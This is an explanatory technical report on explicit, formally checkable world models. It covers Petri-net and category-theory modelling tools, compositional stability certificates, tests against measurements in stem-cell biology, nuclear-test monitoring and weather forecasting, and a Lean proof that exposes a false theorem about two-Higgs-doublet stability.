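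The plain Petri net doesn't represent time or temperature, so it can't show whether the vaccine stays cold. In the early 2000s, Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom, at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, developed a richer kind, the stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net, to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. The modelling company HASH explains it in a tutorial in the programme's notebook, which the research lab Ink & Switch hosts. The terms "stochastic", "dynamic" and "coloured" each describe a feature it adds to the vaccine example.

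*Coloured* means that a token carries data. The batch's token can record the batch number, expiry date, current temperature and highest temperature so far. A transition can then have a guard, which is a condition on the data. For example, "Release to patients" might fire only if the batch has never been warmer than 8 °C. Otherwise, the batch goes to quarantine.

*Stochastic* means that transitions can fire after random delays. If the van's refrigeration fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the chance of a failure during a ten-hour journey is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

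*Dynamic* means that the data can change continuously while the token stays in one place. After the refrigeration fails, the temperature x might follow

dx/dt = 0.1 × (25 − x)

with time in hours and an outside temperature of 25 °C. A batch that starts at 5 °C then takes about 1.6 hours to reach 8 °C. A failure in the last 1.6 hours of the journey does no harm, so the chance of losing the batch is 8.0%, not 9.5%. Neither the failure rate nor the physics gives that figure alone.

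A reviewer can change each assumption separately. Raising the outside temperature to 35 °C increases the risk only to 8.6%, whereas doubling the failure rate increases it to 15.4%, so the company should focus on measuring how often refrigeration fails. Modellers can also add random noise to the temperature equation. There is then usually no simple formula for the risk, so they estimate it by running the model many times. Ten thousand runs would typically estimate the 8% figure to within about half a percentage point.

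Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, describes a similar cold-chain model in another Ink & Switch notebook post. He adds that these nets are equivalent to general stochastic hybrid systems, a class broad enough to cover almost every cyber-physical system. This breadth also makes the nets as hard to analyse as the systems they can describe.

### What Petrinaut can compute

Petrinaut is HASH's open-source editor and simulator for these nets. An example in the tutorial shows what a proof can add to a simulation. A supplier refills a customer's nitrogen tank, which holds up to 54 units and starts with 42. Under one policy, the supplier sends a tanker when the level falls to 15, and under another, after the customer has drawn 8 units, not counting nitrogen that boils off. The second policy can deadlock. If enough nitrogen boils off, the tank empties before the count reaches 8, so nobody orders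 a refill and the customer's production line never restarts.

In the tutorial's next model, the customer draws 0.80 units an hour and another 0.16 boil off. At those rates, the tank would run dry before the first order only if 35 units boiled off before the customer drew 8. The chance of that is below one in 10²⁰, so no practical number of ordinary simulation runs would find this deadlock. But if the factory closed for a fortnight, boil-off alone would empty the tank in about 11 days, with no order placed. A search of every reachable state finds the deadlock without anyone having to anticipate a shutdown, though an experienced engineer might well have spotted it anyway in a net this small.

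The tutorial describes several checks. Reachability is whether the system can get into a given state, and coverability is whether it can reach a state with at least a given number of tokens, such as ten broken machines. Boundedness gives the most tokens a place can hold, and a liveness check finds transitions that can never fire. HASH acknowledges that these checks require a finite state space and don't apply directly once tokens carry real-valued data. This restriction is a little too strict for conservation laws, because the argument about the van only counts tokens and would still hold if each token carried a temperature. The restriction does apply to the questions planners mostly ask, such as whether the vaccine can get too warm.

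The results for the full nets therefore come from simulation. HASH's truck-fleet model has eight trucks, each with 19 fields of data, such as the wear on its brakes, engine and tyres. Its semiconductor model has 16 processing chambers, 28 manufacturing steps and up to 50 lots of wafers in progress. Ordinary simulation would need billions of runs to estimate a probability as low as one in a billion. The nets support methods that concentrate the runs on the rare event, which can greatly reduce the computation needed, but the result is still a statistical estimate that depends on the model.

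HASH says that the semiconductor model understates a real factory's output because it doesn't allow staff to split a lot and rework part of it. HASH still considers comparisons between scenarios valid, since every scenario has the same simplification. But a shared simplification can change which policy comes out best. HASH itself notes that splitting lots would reduce the losses from contamination, in which case the best time to stop a machine for maintenance may well be later.

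### CatColab and models made from parts

CatColab is a web application from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, in which several people can edit a formal model at once. It offers a range of modelling languages instead of one very general one. In May 2025, Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described the software as early alpha, with composition of models, specifications and verification still planned. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), the software added support for Petri nets in January 2026, with three analyses. Two are simulations, one using differential equations for large populations and one using random events for individuals. The third is a model checker that proves whether the net can reach certain states.

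Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) reports that by June, users could build models from parts in all of CatColab's languages. One demonstration joins two copies of a predator–prey diagram so that the rabbit is the predator in one and the prey in the other.

An epidemic model shows how the equations combine. The basic version is a Petri net with places for susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Infection takes one susceptible and one infectious person and returns two infectious people, and recovery moves one person from infectious to recovered. To simulate the net, the software can use the law of mass action, under which each transition happens at a rate proportional to the product of its inputs. With S, I and R for the numbers of people, this gives

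dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Now suppose a hospital team has its own net, in which infectious people enter hospital at rate η and later recover. The two teams join their nets by declaring that "infectious" and "recovered" are the same places in both. Each transition contributes its own terms to the equations, so the software can add −ηI to the second equation without anyone rewriting the first team's model.

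The combined model can still be wrong. Suppose βS starts at 0.2 per day and γ is 0.1, so each case initially causes two more. If η is 0.02, each case in the combined model causes 0.2/0.12, or about 1.7. That is right if γ covered only people who recover at home. But if the first team fitted γ to everyone who stopped being infectious, including those who went into hospital, the combined model counts hospital patients twice and makes the epidemic look milder than it is. The software would not flag this error, because the places match and the equations are well formed, so someone who knows what γ covered has to check for it.

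The diagram also does not fully determine the equations. Topos Institute's *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 2* (2026) distinguishes a balanced version of mass action from unbalanced versions, in which the user sets rates either for each transition or for each place. Two teams can therefore simulate different equations from identical diagrams, so an auditor should check which version each team used as well as the diagram.

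This way of working is older than ARIA's programme. AlgebraicJulia, a family of packages for the Julia programming language, applies category theory to modelling and simulation, and mathematicians have applied the same ideas to the stock-and-flow diagrams common in public health. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) sets out the theory, including how to join diagrams together and how to stratify them, which means splitting a population into groups. Combining the three-place epidemic net with four age groups gives 12 places. It also gives four recovery transitions and 16 infection transitions, since each susceptible group can catch the disease from each infectious group. Generating these from two small diagrams is less tedious and error-prone than writing them by hand, but the modeller still needs data for the 16 infection rates.

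The newer software has only partly caught up with the older packages. The June release of CatColab could call on Julia for just one proof-of-concept analysis. In July 2026, Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, presented a link to Decapodes.jl, a package that simulates physical quantities spread over space. His example, a known model of plants competing for water, has one part for surface water w and one for plant biomass n:

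∂w/∂t = a − w − wn² + νL(w)

∂n/∂t = wn² − mn + Δn

Here a is rainfall, νL(w) is water running downhill, m is the plants' death rate and Δn is the spread of plants. The user joins the parts by sharing w and n. Each part has its own copy of the uptake term wn², and sharing the variables doesn't keep the copies equal. If one team changed its copy, plants could grow on water that never left the soil. Cuffaro acknowledges that CatColab doesn't yet type-check such models and only stores the data, because the theory behind this kind of check is still under development. The most physically realistic models in CatColab therefore lack type-checking, which is the main argument for using it.

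### Proofs as diagrams in alifib

A third tool, alifib, is a programming language and proof assistant for a narrower purpose. Its developer, Amar Hadzihasanovic, calls it experimental in the Ink & Switch notebook. Programs in alifib are diagrams, and the run of a program is a diagram one dimension higher.

In his simplest example, the data are strings of the letters a and b, and one rule allows "ab" to become "ba". Starting from "abab", a user applies the rule three times and reaches "bbaa". The software keeps the steps as a two-dimensional object, with the starting string as its lower edge and the result as its upper edge. A larger example evaluates 57 × (12 + 30) and returns the whole calculation, with the answer, 2,394, at its edge. A person or an AI system can search for the steps, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks each one.

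This suits the original safety aim, where an auditor wants evidence of what a system did. A scientist could also use such a record to check that a published result follows from the stated rules. But alifib does not simulate physical systems, and a record of every step of a large climate simulation might be too big to store. The record would also not show whether the equations behind a calculation were right.

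### Who uses the software

| Software and analysis | Kind of result |
|---|---|
| Petri nets in Petrinaut: search of all reachable states | Proof, if there are finitely many states |
| Petrinaut: runs with random events and continuous data | Simulation |
| CatColab: reachability in Petri nets | Proof about the net |
| CatColab: differential-equation and random-event runs | Simulation |
| CatColab: type checking | Mechanical check of form, not yet available for spatial physics |
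| alifib: a checked run | Proof that a result follows from stated rules |

Working software shows that people can write models of a certain kind and get results from them, but not that the results are correct or better than an engineer would have got with her usual simulator. Comparisons would settle that, and repeated use by people with no stake in the programme would be good indirect evidence.

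These tools have had little outside use so far. An early package listing, Socket's *@hashintel/petrinaut*, described Petrinaut as not ready for use. Its developer, HASH, says that anyone can now run it free in a browser and that it drives supply-chain modelling in HASH's commercial platform. According to HASH's *text to simulation*, it also has an AI assistant that turns a plain-language description into a net. HASH reports working with industrial firms but doesn't name them. In the *CatColab* README, the developers warn users not to store anything critical or sensitive in the tool. The mathematician John Baez discussed CatColab in a 2025 thread, *ACT for Public Health*, which suggests some interest beyond the institute but isn't evidence that a health agency uses it. Hadzihasanovic names no outside users of alifib.

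The tools are also only beginning to work together. CatColab has an experimental feature that imports Petri nets from Petrinaut. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* announces a shared platform on which the programme's teams can combine their tools and keep versions of their models. If the common foundation proves useful, a planner should eventually be able to build a Petri net in one tool, simulate it in a second and check it in a third without rewriting it.

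### Combining certificates of stability

Capucci and Myers go beyond joining equations and ask when proofs about the parts can be combined into a proof about the whole. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985. Each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. In the vaccine example, the clinic's part might assume that every batch arrives below 8 °C, and the van's part might guarantee this if the refrigeration works. The proof about the clinic doesn't depend on how the van is insulated. To certify the combination, an engineer checks only that the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply each part's assumption.

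Their main new result applies this to stability, meaning that a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. The classical tool is a Lyapunov function, which works like stored energy. It is zero at the normal state, positive elsewhere, and decreases unless an outside influence keeps disturbing the system. An engineer who finds one has proved stability without solving the system's equations.

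Take two regions of a power grid, and let x and y measure how far each is from its normal state. Each region settles down by itself but also disturbs the other with strength c:

dx/dt = −x + cy

dy/dt = −y + cx

Use x² and y² as the Lyapunov functions. Since 2cxy is never more than x² + c²y², the first region satisfies

d(x²)/dt ≤ −x² + c²y²

and the second satisfies the same inequality with x and y exchanged. Adding the two gives, for the total E = x² + y²,

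dE/dt ≤ −(1 − c²)E

Capucci and Myers call the c² part the slack, meaning the share of each region's settling that the connection may use up. If c is 0.5, the slack is 0.25, so three-quarters of the settling remains and the whole grid is stable. If c is 1 or more, nothing remains and the certificate fails, as it should, because the two regions don't settle down.

With one sign changed, the second equation becomes dy/dt = −y − cx. The two disturbances then cancel in the total, so dE/dt is exactly −2E and the grid is stable however large c is. But each region's certificate includes only the size of its neighbour's influence, not its direction, so the combined certificate still fails once c reaches 1, and the engineer has to analyse both regions together. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness when it treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated.

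The result assumes that every part already has a suitable Lyapunov function, and finding one can be the hardest step. It applies to smooth differential equations around a known equilibrium, without random noise. The assumption about the outside world may depend only on the outside input. Slacks add when certified connections combine, so the engineer has to confirm that enough settling remains. Three connections that each use 0.3 leave 0.1 out of 1, and a fourth of the same size makes the method fail unless someone finds better certificates.

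Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a detailed one if the detailed model maps exactly onto the simplified one, which is rare for real grids. Engineers already knew that stable systems of this kind remain stable when one feeds the next. Capucci and Myers add a common algebra that covers many wirings, but leave practical software to future work. Their approach could be valuable to a grid operator with no interest in AI, because a supplier could provide a certificate for a device without revealing its internal design.

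### How large a model can be

Few published figures show how large a model the programme's own tools can handle. PIPE2, an older and unrelated Petri net program, is advertised as handling hundreds of thousands of states, a number that a model can reach quickly.

| Model | Number of states |
|---|---|
| One nitrogen tank with levels from 0 to 54 | 55 |
| Three such tanks | 166,375 |
| Four such tanks | 9,150,625 |
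| The basic epidemic net in a town of 1,000 people | about 500,000 |
| Two such towns | about 250 billion |
| Eight trucks with 19 fields each, if every field had only two values | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

Current model checkers can go well beyond PIPE2's figure, and some store regular sets of states very compactly, so these numbers aren't hard limits. But each extra tank multiplies the number of states by 55. Simulating one run of the truck model means updating 152 fields, which is easy for a laptop, and doubling the fleet roughly doubles the work. A proof takes much more computation because it covers every run.

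Engineers can avoid listing states by calculating with bounds, but the bounds may grow too wide. For example, the position and velocity of a weight swinging on a frictionless spring trace a circle in suitable units. If an engineer knows both to within 1 mm, the possible states form a small square. After an eighth of a swing, the square has turned by 45 degrees without growing. Software that stores only upper and lower limits for each quantity has to draw a new upright square, √2 times as wide, around the tilted one. If it does this every eighth of a swing, the limits are 16 times as wide after one full swing and 256 times as wide after two, although the real uncertainty hasn't changed.

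Smaller time steps make this worse. As the steps shrink, the growth over one swing rises towards a factor of e^(2π), about 535. Better tools use shapes that can rotate with the system, but they need more memory and computation. For this weight, Omohundro's energy argument avoids the problem, but someone has to know that energy is the right quantity to use.

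## Tests of explicit models against measurements and rival methods

Two long-running tests have compared explicit models with measurements, one in stem-cell biology and one in detecting nuclear explosions. Both models represented uncertainty, and neither was connected with ARIA's programme or with proving an AI safe. If the models did well, the reason could be their explicit structure, their representation of uncertainty or formal reasoning, and planners would want to know which before paying for all three.

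### Stem cells and the rule of unanimity

A mouse embryonic stem cell can keep copying itself or start turning into other tissues. A small group of genes largely controls which it does. These genes make proteins called transcription factors, which switch genes on and off, including others in the group. Biologists know many of these genes but are less sure which regulate which. Several different networks of regulation can explain the same experimental results, so a modeller who picks one may easily pick the wrong one.

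In *A common molecular logic determines embryonic stem cell self‐renewal and reprogramming*, Dunn, Li and colleagues (2018) treated each gene as either on or off and listed possible interactions based on how closely the genes' activity levels rise and fall together. They turned past experiments into constraints, and a program called RE:IN used automated reasoning to find the networks that provably reproduce all of those experiments. In one version, around 100,000 networks did. The team kept them all rather than picking one, and predicted the outcome of a new experiment only if every network gave the same result.

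Suppose biologists know that gene C comes on when A and B are both on. C might need both of them, or either might be enough. The method keeps both rules as possible models and assigns them no probabilities, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. Under both rules, C stays off if A and B are both off, so the method predicts that. If only A is on, the rules give different predictions and the method abstains. The biologists also learn from the abstention which experiment to do next.

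The earlier work, *Defining an essential transcription factor program for naïve pluripotency* (2014), found that 12 components and 16 interactions were enough to explain how stem cells maintain themselves. The model was 70% accurate in predicting the effects of disturbing several genes at once. In 2018, Dunn and colleagues tested whether the same network also explains how more developed cells return to the stem-cell state. They forced genes on or blocked them, then counted the colonies of cells that returned. Experiments supported 96 of the 124 predictions (77.4%) from the final set of networks.

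RE:IN guaranteed that each network fitted the earlier experiments, but it couldn't guarantee that the right network was in the set. In the first round, the networks correctly predicted the effect of 7 out of 11 genes. They predicted that the gene Sall4 would be among the most effective at returning cells to the stem-cell state, but it was the least effective. When the team added this result as a constraint, no network could satisfy it until they allowed more possible interactions. All the networks shared some assumptions, such as that genes are fully on or off and that they all update at the same time. If a shared assumption is wrong, 100,000 networks can all be wrong in the same way. Even in the final set, all the networks made the same wrong prediction in 28 out of 124 cases, so a safety proof that relied on unanimous predictions could have rested on any of those errors.

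An explicit network did help the team make sense of a surprise. An intermediate set of networks predicted that cells need both Klf2 and Klf4, two closely related genes, to return to the stem-cell state, but in the laboratory they needed only Klf2. Measurements showed that Klf2 turns on within two hours and Klf4 only after about two days, which may explain the result. A cell without Klf2 has neither gene active during the early steps, whereas a cell without Klf4 still has Klf2 throughout. The networks were also useful for choosing experiments. They correctly predicted the outcome for six of seven pairs of genes, and the best pairs made the conversion up to 50 times more efficient.

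The team also tested the single network with the fewest interactions. It scored 75.86%, 1.5 percentage points below the full set of networks, which had to agree on each prediction. That gap means very little, because the sampling error with 124 predictions is nearly four points and the single network used a different rule for updating its genes. Still, most of the accuracy seems to have come from fitting an explicit structure to many experiments, and little from keeping every structure that fitted. Keeping the full set did make it possible to abstain when the networks disagreed. If abstentions count as errors, the full set's accuracy falls to 65.1%, which implies that it abstained on about 23 questions.

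As a baseline, Dunn and colleagues generated 10,000 random networks of the same size, and none satisfied all the constraints. That is reassuring, but random networks are a weak baseline. Stronger ones would have been a biologist's guesses, a statistical predictor trained on the same data, or the 30-component network that *Construction and validation of a regulatory network for pluripotency and self-renewal* (2014) offers for the same type of cell. The 77.4% is also only partly a forecast, because the final networks made new predictions about many experiments whose results the team already had, although it left out any result that it had used as a constraint.

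The most convincing evidence comes from applying the networks, without adding any constraints, to a different type of cell, fibroblasts from connective tissue. The networks correctly identified which of seven published gene combinations turn fibroblasts into stem cells. In new experiments, the team added seven other genes one at a time to a standard combination, and the networks correctly predicted which three would help.

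### From twelve genes to a thousand

Other biologists have adopted the method, for example to model a worm's stem cells in *Modeling the C. elegans germline stem cell genetic network using automated reasoning*. But a model of a dozen hand-picked genes is small, and choosing the genes takes expert knowledge that many fields lack. In *Data-driven inference of Boolean networks from transcriptomes to predict cellular differentiation*, Chevalier, Becker and colleagues (2025) started from 1,027 genes and 11,159 possible interactions. They used their solver, BoNesis, to identify the genes the model needed to reproduce the observed behaviour, which numbered between 49 and 79 depending on how they had processed the data.

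At this size, the team sampled 1,584 of the networks that fitted instead of reasoning about all of them. They looked for genetic changes that would turn fat cells into bone-forming cells, and kept any combination of changes that worked in at least 10% of the networks they searched. Then they tried three combinations in the laboratory.

The results were weak. Of the genes that became more active in the treated cells, 57%, 51% and 33% in the three experiments were also more active in real bone-forming cells than in fat cells. The first two figures are well above chance, but the third may not be. Less than 2% of the genes that should have responded did so. The model may not be the cause, because the treatments reduced the activity of the genes they were supposed to silence by only 35–68%. Chevalier and colleagues call the validation preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the prediction or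 the delivery method was poor.

The same paper also compared its automatically chosen genes for blood formation with those in three published, expert-built models. Those three models contain 53 different genes in total, and only two genes appear in all three. An auditor who asked different experts which genes belong in a model of blood formation would therefore get quite different answers.

### Listening for nuclear explosions

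The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the organisation that monitors it runs about 120 seismic stations worldwide. Software in Vienna has to match signals from different stations to the earthquake or explosion that caused them, which is hard because up to 90% of the individual detections are false. In the early 2010s, the automated system missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it reported weren't real, so human analysts corrected its list.

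Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, treated this as a problem of inference. (Stuart Russell later co-wrote the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI.) Let X be a possible set of seismic events and Y the detections at all the stations. Bayes' rule gives

P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often and where events happen, and how large they are. P(Y | X) describes how waves travel through the Earth, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often stations report noise. The software searches for the set of events that maximizes the product P(X)P(Y | X).

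NET-VISA counts a station's failure to detect an explosion as evidence that the explosion didn't happen. If a station had a 90% chance of detecting a supposed explosion but recorded nothing, the odds that it happened fall by 90%, and if the chance was only 10%, they fall by 10%. The older system generally ignored stations that had detected nothing. It also followed fixed rules, such as never accepting a certain kind of secondary wave unless the same station had detected the primary wave. NET-VISA allows for the possibility that the station missed the primary wave. This helped it place one event north of New Zealand about 220 km from the location chosen by analysts, while the older system placed it nearly 900 km away.

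Arora and colleagues trained the model on two and a half months of data and tested it on seven other days. The monitoring organisation then ran its own evaluation, which included the aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. Human analysts supplied the list of real events for each test.

| Test | Real events | Missed by the older system | Missed by NET-VISA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
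| Seven days in 2009, by NET-VISA's developers | 832 | 252 | 96 | 62% |
| Three months in 2012, by the monitoring organisation | 7,898 | 1,977 | 1,084 | 45% |
| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake, by the monitoring organisation | 1,078 | 331 | 216 | 35% |

The independent figures are lower than the roughly 60% the developers reported, partly because some events left too few automatic detections for either system to find. With those events excluded, the reduction in missed events over the three months is about 55%. About half of the events NET-VISA reported matched the analysts' list, a slightly higher share than for the older system, so it did not achieve this reduction simply by reporting everything. After the Tohoku earthquake, 98% of its reported events matched.

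The comparison slightly favoured NET-VISA, because the older system wasn't allowed to propose an event from a detection at an auxiliary station. Using the analysts' list as the reference may have worked against NET-VISA, because some of its supposed false alarms were real events. A denser network of American stations recorded 13 events of magnitude 3 to 4.5 during the test. NET-VISA found seven of them and the analysts found one.

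NET-VISA's advantage probably comes mostly from how honestly it represents uncertainty. The older system used much the same physics for wave travel times, so better physics can't explain the gap. The advantage was also largest where evidence was scarce. Both systems found every event that was surrounded by stations, but when the stations all lay in roughly one direction, the older system found 49% of events and NET-VISA found 77%. NET-VISA used no formal proof, and its search isn't guaranteed to find the most probable explanation.

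The explicit structure did make one possible fault easy to trace to a specific assumption. NET-VISA found five of 12 earthquakes at depths of 500 to 600 km, while the older system found seven. With so few events, the difference might have been chance, but NET-VISA's developers pointed to a line in the model that made every depth down to 700 km equally likely, although some regions are known for deep earthquakes. The version that the organisation later used takes depth into account.

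The monitors worried more about another assumption, that events occur mostly where earthquakes have happened before, because a secret nuclear test might take place somewhere that has never had one. The developers therefore spread one-thousandth of the probability evenly over the globe. For North Korea's 2013 test, the unusual location lowered the score by only 12.7 points, to 821.5 on a logarithmic scale. An auditor can read this safeguard in the model and argue about whether one-thousandth is enough.

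Getting the system into use took much longer than building it. The project began in 2009, and all the organisation's analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018, but only as a supplement, reviewing the older system's list before looking at the events NET-VISA has added. Over the year from July 2018, NET-VISA's automatic list contained 86% of the events in the final reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for the older system's. Yet in June 2023, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) still reported on tests of a full operational configuration. *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future* (Keda, Graham and Villagrán) describes a version included in the software that the organisation provides to national data centres. A planner who hopes to replace a working simulator should probably expect a similar wait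 and budget for years of running both systems.

### The case of the weather

Weather forecasting provides the strongest evidence against explicit models. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture between them. A learned forecast comes from a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather, without built-in equations of motion. The network is a level 1 world model, the kind whose assumptions nobody can read.

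*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compares Google DeepMind's neural network, GraphCast, with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physics-based forecast, widely regarded as the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In February 2025 the European Centre began running its own learned model operationally alongside the physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

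Learned models can also express uncertainty. Forecasters usually estimate it by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a network trained to produce a range of possible forecasts. GenCast's range beat the European Centre's on 97% of 1,320 targets. Expressing uncertainty, the benefit that helped NET-VISA most, therefore doesn't require an explicit model, and someone who wants to know the chance of rain has little reason to insist on one.

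In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well a neural network forecasts unprecedented weather. They removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from its training data, then tested it on category 5 storms. It predicted storms that were much too weak. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

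Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined real records instead of altered training data in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The European Centre's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind consistently better than several leading learned models, including GraphCast. The learned models tended to underestimate record heat, and their error was larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Power grids fail on such days, so an engineer who sizes equipment for them has good reason to keep using a physics-based model. Newer networks may narrow the gap, particularly if their developers train them on simulated extremes, but those simulations would have to come from a physics-based model.

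Learned weather forecasts depend on explicit models. They are trained mostly on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. Most also start from an estimate of today's weather produced by a physics-based system. The comparison therefore shows only that forecasters can do without the physical equations in the last step, when they compute the forecast from that estimate.

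*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes physics simulators, which can come with explicit assumptions about where they are valid, from learned simulators, which depend on assumptions about their data and how far they generalise. The assumptions behind learned simulators are harder to check before conditions change. But neither kind of model in the weather comparison had a formal proof, and conventional weather models also contain many approximations that their developers tuned by hand. The conventional model's success with record extremes is evidence for writing down the physics, but it does not show whether formal verification is valuable.

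The weather results only partly contradict NET-VISA's, because NET-VISA was compared with a different kind of method. In the published comparisons, its probability calculations worked better than a set of hand-written rules, but those comparisons didn't include a neural network trained on the same detections. Such a network might have done as well on ordinary earthquakes, for which analysts supply thousands of corrected examples, but it would have had very few nuclear tests to learn from.

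Combining physics-based and learned models may work best. In December 2025, the American weather agency NOAA introduced a forecast that pools runs from one model of each kind, and reported that it did better on most measures than either model alone. This suggests that an operator with a good physics-based simulator could benefit from adding a learned model, and that an explicit model could be worth having for an operator with only a learned one, even if the explicit model's average error is larger.

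### Models that AI systems write

Explicit models would be easier to justify if AI systems could write them well and with little effort. In the test described earlier, language models often produced well-formed descriptions of games but seldom exact ones, which suggests that getting the form right is easier than getting the content right. Other tests have scored models by how well they predict data, which is closer to what a scientist wants.

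*BoxingGym* (Gandhi et al., 2025) tests language models in ten simulated environments built from models in fields such as ecology and psychology. The language model has to choose experiments, propose an explanation and revise it. Its score depends partly on whether another AI can make correct predictions from the explanation. GPT-4o struggled, and letting it write an explicit statistical model didn't reliably help, which counts against the view that explicit structure is useful in itself. However, GPT-4o is now very old, and current systems are far better at mathematics and programming, so future tests may turn out differently. The result is still a reason to include a version without the explicit model in those tests.

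Google reported a stronger result later that year. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program, score it on data, and repeatedly rewrite the most promising versions. Fourteen of the resulting models forecast American COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams. The comparison was retrospective, which is easier than forecasting an epidemic as it unfolds, but the ensemble is a strong baseline, unlike random networks.

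The improvement in that test came from repeated scoring against measurements. The system could use any method that raised the score, including ones no epidemiologist would consider an explanation of how a disease spreads. This approach works only if there is a good way to score the results, which planners seldom have for rare disasters.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* makes a sensible but untested proposal to use formal checks as part of the feedback to a language model. The language model would write a small probabilistic program, a model checker would look for ways the program violates a specification, and the language model would revise it. In the paper's example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut that is safe according to its model, but the model was built without any observations of the forklifts that use the shortcut. A check of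 the program alone would pass the shortcut, so the proposal also needs an estimate of how well the model covers each part of the warehouse. The verifier could then mark the route as uncertified.

Tools can also help human modellers work faster. This was one aim of ASKEM, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that funded software to extract models from scientific papers and code, adapt them and run them. Saving time would reduce C, the extra cost of rigour in the earlier formula, but it wouldn't show that B, the benefit over the next-best tool, had grown. To measure that, evaluators would need to give the same problem to two groups of modellers, one with the tools and one without, and compare both their forecast errors and their hours.

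### Misuse of accurate biological models

Accurate models can be misused. A model that predicts which genetic changes turn one type of cell into another could help doctors repair bone, while an equally accurate model of a disease-causing organism might help someone make it more dangerous with less trial and error. The stem-cell networks pose little risk of this, but the same methods could in principle apply to other organisms.

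Explicit models carry a particular risk of misuse. A network of 12 genes fits on a page, so it is easy to copy and an expert can see why it works. A malicious biologist could also use the model's abstentions to choose the next experiment, just as an honest one would. Learned models carry risks too, and a large one can be very capable without anyone understanding it, but it is harder to memorise.

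The usual reply is that the owner can restrict access. A laboratory could keep a sensitive model on its own computers, answer questions only from people it has vetted, and record what they ask. It could still publish the method and validation results. The test-ban organisation already does something similar by giving outside researchers access to its data through a platform it controls. Arora and colleagues worked under this restriction, which evidently didn't prevent a useful result.

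This reply is good for models that depend on private measurements, but weaker for models that anyone could rebuild from published papers. AI systems that write scientific software are making such rebuilding easier. Restricting access also means that fewer people can audit the assumptions, and allowing such audits is one of the main reasons to have an explicit model. Vetted auditors could do some of that work, but they would probably miss errors that a wider group would catch.

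Modellers can often avoid the problem by leaving out the dangerous detail. A health planner can use infection and recovery rates to estimate how many hospital beds an epidemic will require, without modelling how the pathogen's genes produce those rates. Such a model is less useful to a biologist, but it is enough for the planner and can be open to everyone.

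## Errors and uncertainty exposed in physics, chemistry and simulation code

A model can be useful before it has forecast anything, if writing it down exposes a mistake. Some physicists and chemists now look for such mistakes with proof assistants, which are languages for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. The most popular is Lean. Other researchers have traced how uncertainty passes through an existing simulation, without checking the theory behind it.

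### A false theorem about Higgs fields

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, adds a second. Its potential gives the energy of each pair of field values, and the model makes sense only if the potential is stable, meaning this energy can't fall without limit. In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a test for stability that became a standard reference. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) showed that the test fails in some borderline cases.

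One can write the potential as

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

where K is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they relate to each other. For a fixed k, this is an ordinary quadratic in K. It has a lower limit if J₄ is positive, or if J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when every k meets this condition.

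But each k can have its own lower limit, and these limits may fall without bound as k changes. Stability requires one limit that holds for every k. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². The only k that makes J₄ zero is (1, 0, 0), where J₂ is also zero, so this potential passes the test. The problem appears as k approaches that point along the circle k₁ = cos θ, k₂ = −sin θ. The lowest energy for each k is −J₂²/(4J₄).

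| θ (radians) | Lowest energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | −99.8 |
| 0.01 | about −10,000 |

The energy has no lower limit, so the potential is unstable.

Tooby-Smith came across the error while trying to add a standard result to Physlib, a shared library of physics in Lean. He chose this paper because he expected it to be easy to formalise and probably right. On paper, it is easy to slip from "every k has a limit" to "one limit holds for every k", but Lean doesn't accept a proof of the first as a proof of the second. Because a failed proof doesn't make a theorem false, Tooby-Smith also constructed the counterexample, and Lean checked that it passes the 2006 test but is unstable. He then proved a correct test, which requires J₄ never to be negative and a single number c to satisfy J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ whenever J₂ is negative.

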